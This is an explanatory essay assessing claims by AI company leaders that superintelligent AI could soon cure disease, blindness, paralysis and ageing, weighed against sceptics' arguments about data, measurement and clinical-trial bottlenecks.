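# Could superintelligent AI cure blindness, paralysis and death? The claims, the evidence, and the problems of trust, control and dependence

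## What is claimed, and how a cure reaches patients

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. No existing system is generally agreed to qualify. Several heads of AI companies forecast that superintelligence, or AI somewhat short of it, will let medicine cure most diseases within years of its arrival. Some go further and say that blind people will see, paralysed people will walk, and people will live to 150 or for as long as they like. These cures are still hypothetical, and drug company executives and many scientists doubt that they will arrive that soon. People also disagree about whether patients could trust a treatment that no human understands, and about who would hold power over the people who came to need it.

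### The claims on record

The most detailed forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence would be more capable still, though public debate seldom distinguishes the two. Once powerful AI exists, Amodei expects it to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to 10, chiefly because he thinks a few key discoveries drive the field and more talent would produce many more of them.

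He listed what might follow: prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a drop of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He also wrote that the list was "not based on any rigorous methodology" and would almost certainly be wrong in the details. He was describing a world in which everything goes right, including alignment, which means that an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers and users intend.

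In July 2026 Amodei acknowledged to the health news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years' worth of science each year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In August he wrote on X that "saying that AI will cure cancer is more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", as quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI. No drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market by then.

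The forecast reappeared within weeks, when *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported it on 23 September. On 10 November, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors in its coming share sale. *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* (Financial Express) quotes Amodei as saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

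That sentence leaves out most of the conditions in the essay. In 2024 the countdown began only when powerful AI arrived, and the goals differed from disease to disease, as EconoTimes noted in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). Amodei then expected most cancer to disappear, heart disease to get better treatment, and most mental illness to be curable. The end date has hardly changed. He wrote in 2024 that an "aggressive" AI timeline would achieve the whole list in seven to 12 years, so between 2031 and 2036, and less than a decade from November 2026 also ends in 2036. He now forecasts what he described in 2024 as the fast scenario. He made the new forecast to people deciding whether to buy shares in an offering of 825 million at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 to $64 billion in total. This is a reason for care, though it does not make the forecast false. In the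 essay, he himself worried that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI.

Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His predictions about AI vary in their timing. According to NDTV, he has suggested that AI could bring the "end of disease", or cures for all diseases, within a decade. In February 2026 he predicted that a new golden age of discovery would begin in 10 to 15 years, according to *DeepMindin johtaja ennustaa* (2026), from the Finnish finance site Salkunrakentaja. In May he expected cures for major diseases "within our lifetimes", according to *2030年AGI倒數計時？*, from the Taiwanese finance site 鉅亨網.

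Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, hedged more than either. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote in a blog post of 23 September 2025, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces and The Independent also reported. Compute is computing power, and 10 gigawatts is roughly the electrical output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman wrote that the same amount of compute might instead provide a custom tutor for every student on earth, and he argued for building enough for both. According to Transformer, AI data centres worldwide already draw about 30 gigawatts. That total covers every firm and every purpose, so it cannot refute Altman's tentative claim, but it does show how little can be concluded from his figure of 10 gigawatts.

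Elon Musk's claims are about restoring lost abilities. His company Neuralink makes brain-computer interfaces, devices that replace a lost function by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Its Telepathy implant lets paralysed people move a cursor by thought. Blindsight, which is still in development, would send a camera's images straight to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. In the summer of 2025 Musk said the resulting vision would be "Initially low resolution, but ultimately very high resolution," according to IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'*. On 28 January 2026 he announced that Blindsight needed only regulatory approval before it could be given to a first patient, El Español's *Elon Musk quiere curar la ceguera este año* (2026) reports. In later posts, which Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* gives in French,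 he promised sight even to people who have never seen. He also hoped that within a few years Neuralink would carry the brain's signals to the limbs, so that paralysed people could use their hands and walk.

Musk's dates have slipped before. In March 2025 he promised a first human Blindsight implant by the end of that year. On 3 December 2026 he said it would come "soon", and nobody had yet received one, according to the Romanian news report *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). In July 2024 he spoke of a thousand Neuralink patients by 2026, but the company counted 21 trial participants in January 2026. Clubic adds that nobody has walked again thanks to a Neuralink implant.

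### Disease, disability and ageing

Curing disease, restoring lost abilities and ending death from ageing are different medical problems, though people often treat them as one. Curing a disease means stopping a process that is still going on. Restoring a lost ability also requires regrowing dead tissue or building a machine to do its work. Amodei makes this distinction when he expects prevention of Alzheimer's but warns that existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse". Ending death from ageing is harder still, because ageing affects every organ and resumes after each repair. Even success at this hardest task would not guarantee success at the others. A treatment that ended ageing would have to deal with heart disease and most cancer, since these are what old people die of, but it could leave someone who was born blind still unable to see.

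Of the four men, Amodei comes closest to making the claim about ageing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos he called a doubled lifespan "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In the essay he wrote that people who live to 150 may reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years to their lives faster than they live them, so that most people alive today could live as long as they want. He saw "no guarantee" that biology allows it. None of the four men promises an end to death itself in these statements.

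"Blindness", "paralysis" and "death" each cover many different problems. Blindness can start in the eye, when the lens clouds over or the light-sensing cells of the retina die. It can also start in the optic nerve, which glaucoma damages, or in the brain, after a stroke. Surgeons already replace clouded lenses routinely. An implant in the visual cortex would bypass a damaged eye or optic nerve, but would do little for a patient whose visual cortex is damaged. In people born blind, the visual cortex has never received an image from the eyes and may not be able to interpret one. IBTimes UK points out that it is unknown whether Blindsight could give useful sight across such different causes.

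The treatment for paralysis also depends on where the fault lies. After a spinal cord injury, the patient still intends to move, but the signal doesn't reach the muscles. In motor neurone disease, the nerve cells that carry the signal die, and in muscular dystrophy, the muscle itself wastes away. Musk's idea of picking up the signal in the brain and sending it past the damaged cord suits a spinal injury, but it would not rebuild wasted muscle. Even "cancer", often listed as a single disease to cure, covers more than 200 diseases, according to Transformer. A person who never aged could still die in a car crash, a fire or an epidemic, or be murdered.

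"Cure" is the most loosely used of these words. Strictly, a cure removes the disease and leaves the patient needing no further treatment, as when a course of antibiotics clears an infection. A maintenance treatment works only while it continues, like insulin for diabetes, a daily pill for blood pressure, or an implant that needs its maker's support. Restoration returns a lost ability, either because doctors repair the body or because a device does part of the body's work. Blindsight, if it worked, would restore an ability but depend on continued maintenance, so it would not be a cure, even though Musk wants to "cure" blindness according to El Español's headline. Rejuvenation returns aged tissue to a younger state and lowers the patient's risk of death to that of a younger person, so a treatment that only smooths the skin does not qualify.

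### From target to approved drug

A new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that plays a part in the disease. Researchers look for a compound that changes what the target does. They then alter the compound until the body can absorb and tolerate it, and test it in cells and animals. If the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), agrees, they begin trials in people. They establish safety and dose in phase 1, look for first signs of an effect in phase 2, and seek proof in larger groups in phase 3, normally by assigning patients at random to the new drug or a comparison. The company then submits its results to the regulator and has to learn to manufacture the drug at scale.

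Salkunrakentaja reports that a drug takes more than ten years and about $2.5 billion to develop, and that only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials are approved. NDTV gives 10 to 12 years, the great majority of them spent on testing and review after the first search for a molecule. These are round numbers from news outlets and give only a rough sense of scale. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, cites a user of X who found a mean of 14 years from first human test to approval among the 20 most recently approved drugs. That count is unverified and the sample is small, but if it is right, the human stage alone now takes longer than NDTV's estimate for the whole process.

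A 10% success rate would mean about a 46% chance of passing each of the three phases, if the phases were equally hard and the regulator approved every drug that passed them (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.10). Real phases are not equally hard, but on the same assumptions, if better candidates had an 80% chance at each phase, about half would succeed. Each drug would still have to wait for its trials to finish, which matters for Hassabis's talk of weeks. In NDTV's version, AI compresses drug discovery, which is the search for a molecule. 鉅亨網 reports that his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is trying to shrink the whole ten-year development cycle to months or even weeks. That is a far larger claim, because it would have to include the trials.

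Trials sometimes go quickly. Amodei gives the example of the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. He explains that trials are often slow because many drugs barely work, and a small benefit takes a very large trial to detect. He notes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of survival. An approved drug may therefore fall far short of a cure, and the number of approvals is a poor measure of how many diseases have been cured.

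Implants follow their own path to patients. The FDA gave Blindsight its Breakthrough Device designation in September 2024. This brings quicker exchanges with the agency and a faster review, but it does not permit a human trial, as Clubic explains. It also doesn't mean that the FDA has found that the device works. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had agreed to a pivotal trial of Telepathy, the kind of trial a company uses to support its request for approval. *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* reports that this trial concerns the control of digital devices by paralysed people. It will not test sight or walking.

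How long a trial lasts depends heavily on its endpoint, the outcome that the researchers measure. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer that if the endpoint is survival, or complete remission for five years, researchers have to wait, however good the drug. This is largely consistent with Amodei's observation, since a large difference in deaths between two groups of patients can show within months, but observing five years of remission takes at least five years.

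A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome people care about, such as the size of a tumour or the level of a protein in the blood. Using one can save years, but a drug may improve the measure and leave the patient no better off. This problem is worst for treatments for ageing, because the outcome takes decades to appear, and Amodei guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing researchers lack. Implants for blind people raise a different difficulty, because flashes of light are easy to record but the outcome that matters is whether the wearer can recognise a cup or cross a room.

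### The mortality hazard

Assessing claims about ageing requires the concept of the mortality hazard, which is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die within it. Ageing, in statistical terms, is the rise in this hazard over adult life. If medicine stopped the rise, so that a person faced the same small hazard *m* every year, the average remaining life would be 1/*m* years.

To see why, imagine a town of 1,000 people where *m* is 0.001 and a newcomer takes the place of anyone who dies. On average one person dies each year. Over 1,000 years that makes 1,000 deaths, or one per place, so each occupant survives 1,000 years on average. (The chance of still being alive after *t* years is about e<sup>−*mt*</sup>, and the area under that curve is 1/*m*.) Typical survival is somewhat shorter than the average, because half of the original townspeople would be dead after about 690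 years, and nearly one in ten within the first century.

The hazard is also the sum of the hazards from each cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents contribute 0.0004 a year to the town's hazard, violence 0.0001, and infections and everything else 0.0005. If the town abolished violence, *m* would fall to 0.0009 and the average remaining life would rise from 1,000 years to about 1,110. Halving accidents instead would raise it to 1,250. Only a hazard of zero would remove the limit, and a treatment for ageing would not prevent car accidents.

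## The case that superintelligence would bring cures within years

Amodei's forecast of up to a century of medical progress within a decade depends on an argument about what holds research back. He starts by supposing that someone has built powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of copies would work on separate problems or collaborate on a large one. They would have no bodies, but they could order materials, run laboratory robots and direct human staff. In 2024 he thought such a system might exist as early as 2026, but he sets the date aside and asks how much good the system could do in the five to 10 years after it arrived.

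### What more intelligence can speed up

Economists call the extra output from one more worker or machine the marginal return to labour or capital. This return depends on what else is available, so an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence. He thinks superior minds would not transform the world within days, because they would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments, but he finds it equally implausible that they would add very little. The remaining question is what would run short in each field once intelligence is plentiful.

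He names five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow no faster when the scientist is more intelligent, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so if the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm people, which he assumes an aligned AI would respect. The fifth is physical law, which nobody can get around.

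He thinks the first three matter most in biology and are closely linked. Growing a bacterial culture can take days or weeks, an animal experiment months, and a study of long-term outcomes in people decades. Biologists have huge amounts of data, but little of it isolates one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. Human constraints apply later, in clinical trials.

Most of these limits can loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might design a test in cells that replaces a test in animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow intelligence badly at first, but expects it to find ways around everything except physical law eventually. At Davos in January 2025, he still named "the physical world and limits on human institutions" as the main obstacles, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes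 A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025).

### AI in the role of the biologist

Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new ways of measuring, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. His argument depends on the AI being able to get better data, because an AI that only analysed existing measurements could not help much when those were poor. Many biologists expect less of AI because they think of it as a way to analyse data, which Amodei calls the most common misconception about his argument.

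Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, said Amodei's essay had inspired him, but he described a more modest role for the company's current models. The work he described in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026) was mostly analysis, annotation and coordination, with humans still making the critical discoveries. He also wants models to rank hypotheses for scientists who would like to run 100 experiments but can pay for only 10.

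Choosing which experiments to run could matter a great deal. Suppose three of 100 possible experiments would succeed. Running ten at random would find 0.3 of them on average, while a perfect ranking would put all three in the first ten, a tenfold gain with no extra laboratory work. Nobody can rank experiments perfectly without already knowing much about their results. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei admitted in July 2026 that AI was not yet delivering ten years of science a year, and he blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research.

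### The compressed 21st century

The central inference concerns where progress in biology comes from. Amodei estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, and that these few discoveries drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or for changing them in a precise, programmable way. His examples include:

- CRISPR, which edits genes at a chosen place
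- mRNA vaccines, which researchers can quickly redesign for a new infection
- cheap genome sequencing and better microscopes
- CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a cancer

He believes that many more talented, creative researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives several reasons. A tiny number of scientists make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, so money was not the main thing they needed. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. AlphaFold also solved a problem that decades of careful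 modelling had failed to solve.

That tenfold rate yields his 50 to 100 years of progress in five to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

A tenfold rise in key discoveries would speed up biology as a whole tenfold only if the rest of biology and medicine followed from those discoveries. If they drove exactly half of progress and the other half continued at today's pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). That makes 55 years of progress in ten, or about 27 in five. Amodei says that the rest mostly does follow, but he offers little evidence for this, although nearly half of the forecast speedup depends on it.

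He also explains why he doesn't predict more than a tenfold speedup. Suppose a result needs five rounds of mouse experiments and each takes six months. The result will take two and a half years no matter who plans the experiments, but a thousand such projects could run at the same time. He is therefore open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, of 1,000 years of progress in five to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The thousand projects would also need a thousand sets of mice, and people or robots to look after them.

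### Was talent the scarce ingredient?

His historical reasons are weaker because each starts from a discovery that succeeded. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets money, students and equipment, so a second discovery may owe as much to those as to skill. Some famous successes came from cheap, improvised projects, but nobody has counted the similar projects that failed, so it's hard to say how often ingenuity succeeds.

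The two leading examples, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, are also less clear than they look. Biologists got their first good clue to what CRISPR does for bacteria in the 2000s, when they matched pieces of it to the DNA of viruses. They could do that only because sequencing had by then filled databases with genomes. So part of the 25 years was spent waiting for sequencing and the data it produced, and only part for a clever idea. With mRNA vaccines, by Amodei's own account, the idea existed but the scientific community failed to support it. More geniuses would not have solved that problem unless they were also better at persuading funders.

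In September 2026, Anthropic used about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database, and they found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). The company says the agents did this mostly on their own. Its experts don't know what the system does, so it is unclear whether biologists will find any use for it. The agents have reached roughly the point where biologists stood with CRISPR in the 1980s, and we don't yet know whether AI can shorten the 25 years of work that followed.

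A fairer test of the talent argument is what happened when the world did add researchers and better tools. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) collects discouraging figures on this. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, one of the tools on Amodei's list, improved a billionfold. Across the American economy, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s while the research effort kept growing.

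OpenAI takes the figures as a sign of how much a new kind of researcher could add, though one could also conclude from them that medicine never lacked talent or tools.

### OpenAI's version of the argument

The paper, published in April 2026, blames specialisation. As knowledge accumulates, scientists train for longer and master a smaller share of it. Louis Pasteur could move from crystals to fermentation to vaccines, but biomedicine now has more than 20 fields, each with its own journals and vocabulary. The philosopher Elijah Millgram calls the result the Great Endarkenment. Past a certain point, he argues, specialists can no longer judge the reasoning in neighbouring fields, and the group as a whole understands less as knowledge grows. OpenAI proposes using AI to translate between fields, because one model can learn from the literature of all of them.

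This explains how research could slow down while the number of scientists rose, and it strengthens Amodei's case at its weakest point. On this account, a thousand more specialists could not supply the breadth of knowledge of one Pasteur, but a model that drew on the whole literature might.

The supporting evidence is early and comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. The company says about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced life sciences work, and roughly three quarters of them use it to search and compare the literature. In one case, doctors had noticed that patients taking dupilumab, an eczema drug, also seemed to lose their food allergies. Before this was published, a colleague gave GPT-5 Pro an anonymised description of a patient, and the model ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. OpenAI chose this example, and one success is little evidence of how often such suggestions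 are right.

The paper also describes laboratories that come closer to Amodei's virtual biologist. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model proposed conditions, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to make its next proposal. After six rounds and more than 36,000 conditions, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40%. This is a closed loop, but each experiment was fast and cheap and the measure of success was obvious, which is true of few questions about human disease.

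AlphaFold cut the wait for a protein's structure from months to minutes, according to OpenAI. Researchers who built on it later submitted new experimental structures at rates 45 to 49% higher than comparable colleagues, according to a 2025 study that the paper cites. That is a large gain for any field but far less than tenfold, which suggests that when one step takes almost no time, the steps around it soon limit overall progress.

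OpenAI seems to accept this. It warns that the gains "will stall" if the United States lacks the capacity to test and manufacture what the models generate. It asks the government for more laboratory automation and trial infrastructure, as well as open data, energy, chips and computing power. Several of these would also benefit OpenAI.

### The forecasts, disease by disease

Amodei is most confident about infections, where medicine made much of the necessary progress in the last century and mRNA technology may lead to "vaccines for anything". He expects exceptions among fast-evolving germs, such as the drug-resistant strains that breed in hospitals. He adds that whether a disease disappears worldwide or only from rich countries depends on poverty.

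Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for some decades, so he reasons that medicine is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century and that AI would speed this up. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, but the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150. Beating the trend would require new methods. He suggests drugs that stop cancers at a very early stage and treatments fitted to each tumour's genome, which today take too much expert time to offer widely. CAR-T has already largely cured some kinds of leukaemia. He expects some rare, difficult cancers to remain.

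He forecasts that better embryo screening would prevent most inherited disease, but this wouldn't help people who already have it. For them, he hopes for a safer and more reliable successor to CRISPR. Disorders that affect a large share of the body's cells may take longest to cure, since the treatment has to reach all of those cells.

His list of forecasts does not include blindness or paralysis. The closest he comes is a footnote listing possible discoveries, including better implants and enough control over stem cells to regrow tissue.

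On lifespan, he again argues from a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so he says another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". He concedes that the first doubling came mostly from saving children and that slowing ageing is a different task, but he expects the trend to continue somehow. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live 200 years. These examples show that some animals can live long lives, but they are little guide to how to extend human life. He admits that even if scientists succeeded within the decade, they might not know it by then.

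### Whether trials would fit into the decade

Any new treatment has to pass clinical trials. OpenAI puts the median time in human testing at 8.3 years for an innovative drug, and reports that only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval. It cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical stage by more than 20%. With a 20% saving, testing would still take about 6.6 years, so a ten-year window would leave time for only one attempt.

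Amodei assumes a much faster process, about a year from start to finish, with "a few tries" for each drug. His estimate relies on drugs having large effects, which smaller trials can detect. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. He thinks regulators could have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine, and he wants less bureaucracy in trials generally. He also hopes better cell and animal models, or simulations, will predict what a drug does in people, so fewer candidates fail.

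Drugs that work this well do exist. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that in August 2026 Amodei recalled his father dying of hepatitis C only a few years before the arrival of antivirals that cure about 95% of patients. His timetable requires drugs this effective to become normal. The Covid vaccines are also an unusually favourable precedent, because so many people were catching the virus that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers appeared within months. Proving that a drug prevents Alzheimer's would take far longer, however well the drug worked. Drug company executives object more broadly that AI cannot remove the need for laboratory work and trials, according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years*.

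### The view that Amodei is too cautious

Some people who expect AI to advance very quickly think Amodei's essay understates the case. Amodei describes a million minds somewhat better than the best human ones, then reasons as if they stay at that level for five to 10 years. These critics see no reason for AI to stop there. They argue that systems that can do research can also improve AI, and could then design better chips, build more power stations and run robot laboratories. Some expect these systems to quickly develop nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, though nobody has yet shown that the kind they imagine is feasible. Such systems might put more thought into a single disease than humanity has put into any subject so far. The critics therefore don't see how anyone could be confident that all the bottlenecks would remain.

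This argument is about superintelligence itself, since what Amodei calls powerful AI is only its starting point. He anticipated the argument in two footnotes. In one, he agrees that AI will probably build more capable AI, but he expects this to affect science less than people imagine, because each increase in intelligence helps less once other factors limit the speed of progress.

An example with invented numbers shows where they disagree. Suppose one step of research takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thinks ten times as fast completes the step in 1.9 months, about five times faster than before, and an AI that thinks 100 times as fast completes it in 1.09 months. If the month of waiting is fixed, no AI can finish in less than a month, so Amodei is right and superintelligence adds little to what powerful AI has already achieved. If the faster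 AI could also find a test that takes only a week, the step would take about ten days, some 30 times faster than today. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around such limits eventually, so the disagreement is largely about timing.

In the other footnote, he writes that a tame forecast is good for society, since the pace he predicts is already close to the most that people could absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason to want slower progress, but it doesn't bear on whether faster progress is possible.

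The critics are right that the essay gives no ground for treating today's waiting times as permanent, but they have not shown how to shorten them. The boldest hope is for a simulated body accurate enough to replace most trials. To build one, an AI would first need detailed measurements of living people over many years, and collecting them would take that long.

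## The case that intelligence is not what medicine lacks

Sceptics think the shortage of measurements from living people is a general problem that would hold up a superintelligent researcher much as it holds up today's researchers. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. Emilia Javorsky trained as a doctor, has run clinical trials, and directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the benefits and risks of powerful technologies. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. Around the time of his diagnosis, 20% of patients survived for five years. When she checked again 14 years later, the figure was 21.9%.

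Javorsky argues that if medicine mainly lacked intelligence, patients should already have gained from the growth of knowledge. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the FDA's yearly drug approvals have stayed flat for decades. She also thinks there are already more brilliant scientists than anyone can supply with laboratories. She concludes that researchers were never the constraint, whereas OpenAI took similar figures as a sign of how much a new kind of researcher could add.

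Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Having a fast-growing literature is different from having a mind that can understand all of it. Javorsky also calls cancer mortality largely flat, whereas Amodei's figure of a 2% yearly fall in death rates adds up to a 45% drop over 30 years. They may be counting different things, since a growing and ageing population can keep the number of deaths steady while the risk at any given age falls. Some of the fall may also come from people giving up smoking, but if Amodei's figure is right, a person's risk of dying from cancer has still fallen.

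### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is the optimists' favourite precedent, but Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit group critical of the AI race, that the breakthrough owed as much to data as to AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and drug designers need to know that shape because a drug has to fit its target. Working out a handful of shapes in the laboratory could take a doctoral student most of their twenties, according to Transformer. For decades, scientists around the world had added their results to a shared collection, the Protein Data Bank.

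DeepMind therefore had a large, clean set of examples, each pairing a protein's sequence with its measured shape. It also knew exactly what the system had to produce, a three-dimensional shape, and could check the answers. In training, a program compares the structures that a model of this kind predicts with the measured ones and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Biologists could then test predictions for new proteins with methods they already trusted.

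Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. The United States has no national store where they can easily search tumour genetics, scans and outcomes together. Hospitals designed their electronic records largely for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other researchers try to repeat them, according to Javorsky. A model trained on that literature would learn its errors too.

The output is also undefined, because a cancer treatment might be a small molecule, a vaccine or a living cell, and cells within the same tumour can carry different mutations. Between 2000 and 2022 the standard list of cancer's "hallmarks", the traits that tumours share, grew from six to more than 14. To check the answer, doctors have to give patients the treatment and see how long they live.

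AI already does well in the parts of cancer medicine that resemble protein folding. Radiologists have labelled huge numbers of mammograms, so a model can learn which ones show a tumour. Chemists have libraries of compounds known to be harmful or safe, so a model can estimate whether a new one will be toxic. These successes support Javorsky's explanation of AlphaFold and suggest that AI could do much more with better data.

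Language models had the same advantages. Their developers trained them on vast amounts of human writing and then had people rate their answers, which takes seconds. Learning how a drug affects the body may take ten years, and there are thousands of possible side effects to check for. Privacy law would also make it hard to collect molecular measurements from enough people.

An AI wouldn't need most of this data if it could calculate how a body behaves from the laws of physics. Javorsky says simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with graphics processors covering the whole Earth. This probably overstates the difficulty, because a useful simulation need not follow every atom. Weather forecasters, for example, use equations for air in bulk instead of tracking each molecule. But nobody has equivalent equations for a liver or an immune system.

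Even single cells are hard to predict. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's 2024 response to Amodei's essay, gives the example of a plant gene moved into the bacterium *E. coli*. Without trying it, nobody can reliably say whether the cell will make a working protein from the gene. When scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the others seemed entirely normal. A superintelligence might find the rules behind such results, but it would need far better measurements to do so.

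### What researchers cannot yet measure

Suppose a tumour stops responding to a drug and a doctor wants to know why. She can take a biopsy, but measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so she sees some of the cells at one moment and can't watch those same cells evolve. Cells in a dish are easier to watch, but they lack the blood supply, immune system and neighbouring organs that shape a real tumour.

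Old records can't fill the gap. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by Transformer, says his field has "piles and piles of data" and that nobody knows how to clean them or whether it can be done. Often nobody wrote down the variable that mattered. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. An AI reading the laboratory's notes would have found no mention of the gasket, and a robot would have had to notice an oily film on the liquid.

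Mice are quicker to study than people, but Javorsky says that 97% of cures in mice fail in humans. Mouse research is also hard to automate. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with research that needs constant small adjustments by hand. He thinks superintelligence could help to change that, but it would also take better machines. Even perfect robots would not shorten the wait for the measurement he would like in his own field, the lifespan of a primate.

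### Faster discovery or better odds

People can agree about these limits and still disagree about how much AI could do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a drug takes three years and testing it in trials takes seven. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes 0.3 years and the drug arrives after 7.3 years instead of ten, so the whole process is only 1.37 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.43 times as fast. This calculation supports the sceptics, but it assumes that AI does nothing to shorten the trials or improve the drugs that enter them.

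Suppose trials still take seven years, but AI improves the drugs so that one in two succeeds instead of one in ten. If each successful drug is a cure, patients get five times as many cures. This supports the optimists, but it assumes that as many drugs enter trials as before and that AI can predict which of them will work in people, which the missing data makes difficult.

Both calculations could be right, because the first measures the wait for one drug and the second measures the number of drugs. Better odds can also shorten the wait for a treatment when every drug tried so far has failed. If researchers tested candidates one after another, they would need an average of ten attempts at the old success rate and two at the new one, so the trials would take 14 years instead of 70. The real saving would be smaller because companies test several candidates at once and drop many failures early.

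### A drug that works still needs proof

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company that is sure of its drug must still recruit patients, ship the doses, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome.

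Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after the menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in women. About 84% of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. So osteoporosis researchers already have a good way of choosing drugs before the final trials, which is something like what AI is meant to provide for other diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

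A much stronger drug would change these numbers. Suppose that 1% of untreated women break a bone each year and a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 600 treated and 600 untreated women, about six would break a bone, all of them untreated. If the drug did nothing, the chance of six fractures all falling in that group would be only 1 in 64. A trial of 1,200 women could therefore give fairly good evidence within a year, though the trial would not show whether the drug was safe after ten years. Amodei has this kind of drug and trial in mind. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't think this will help with most drugs.

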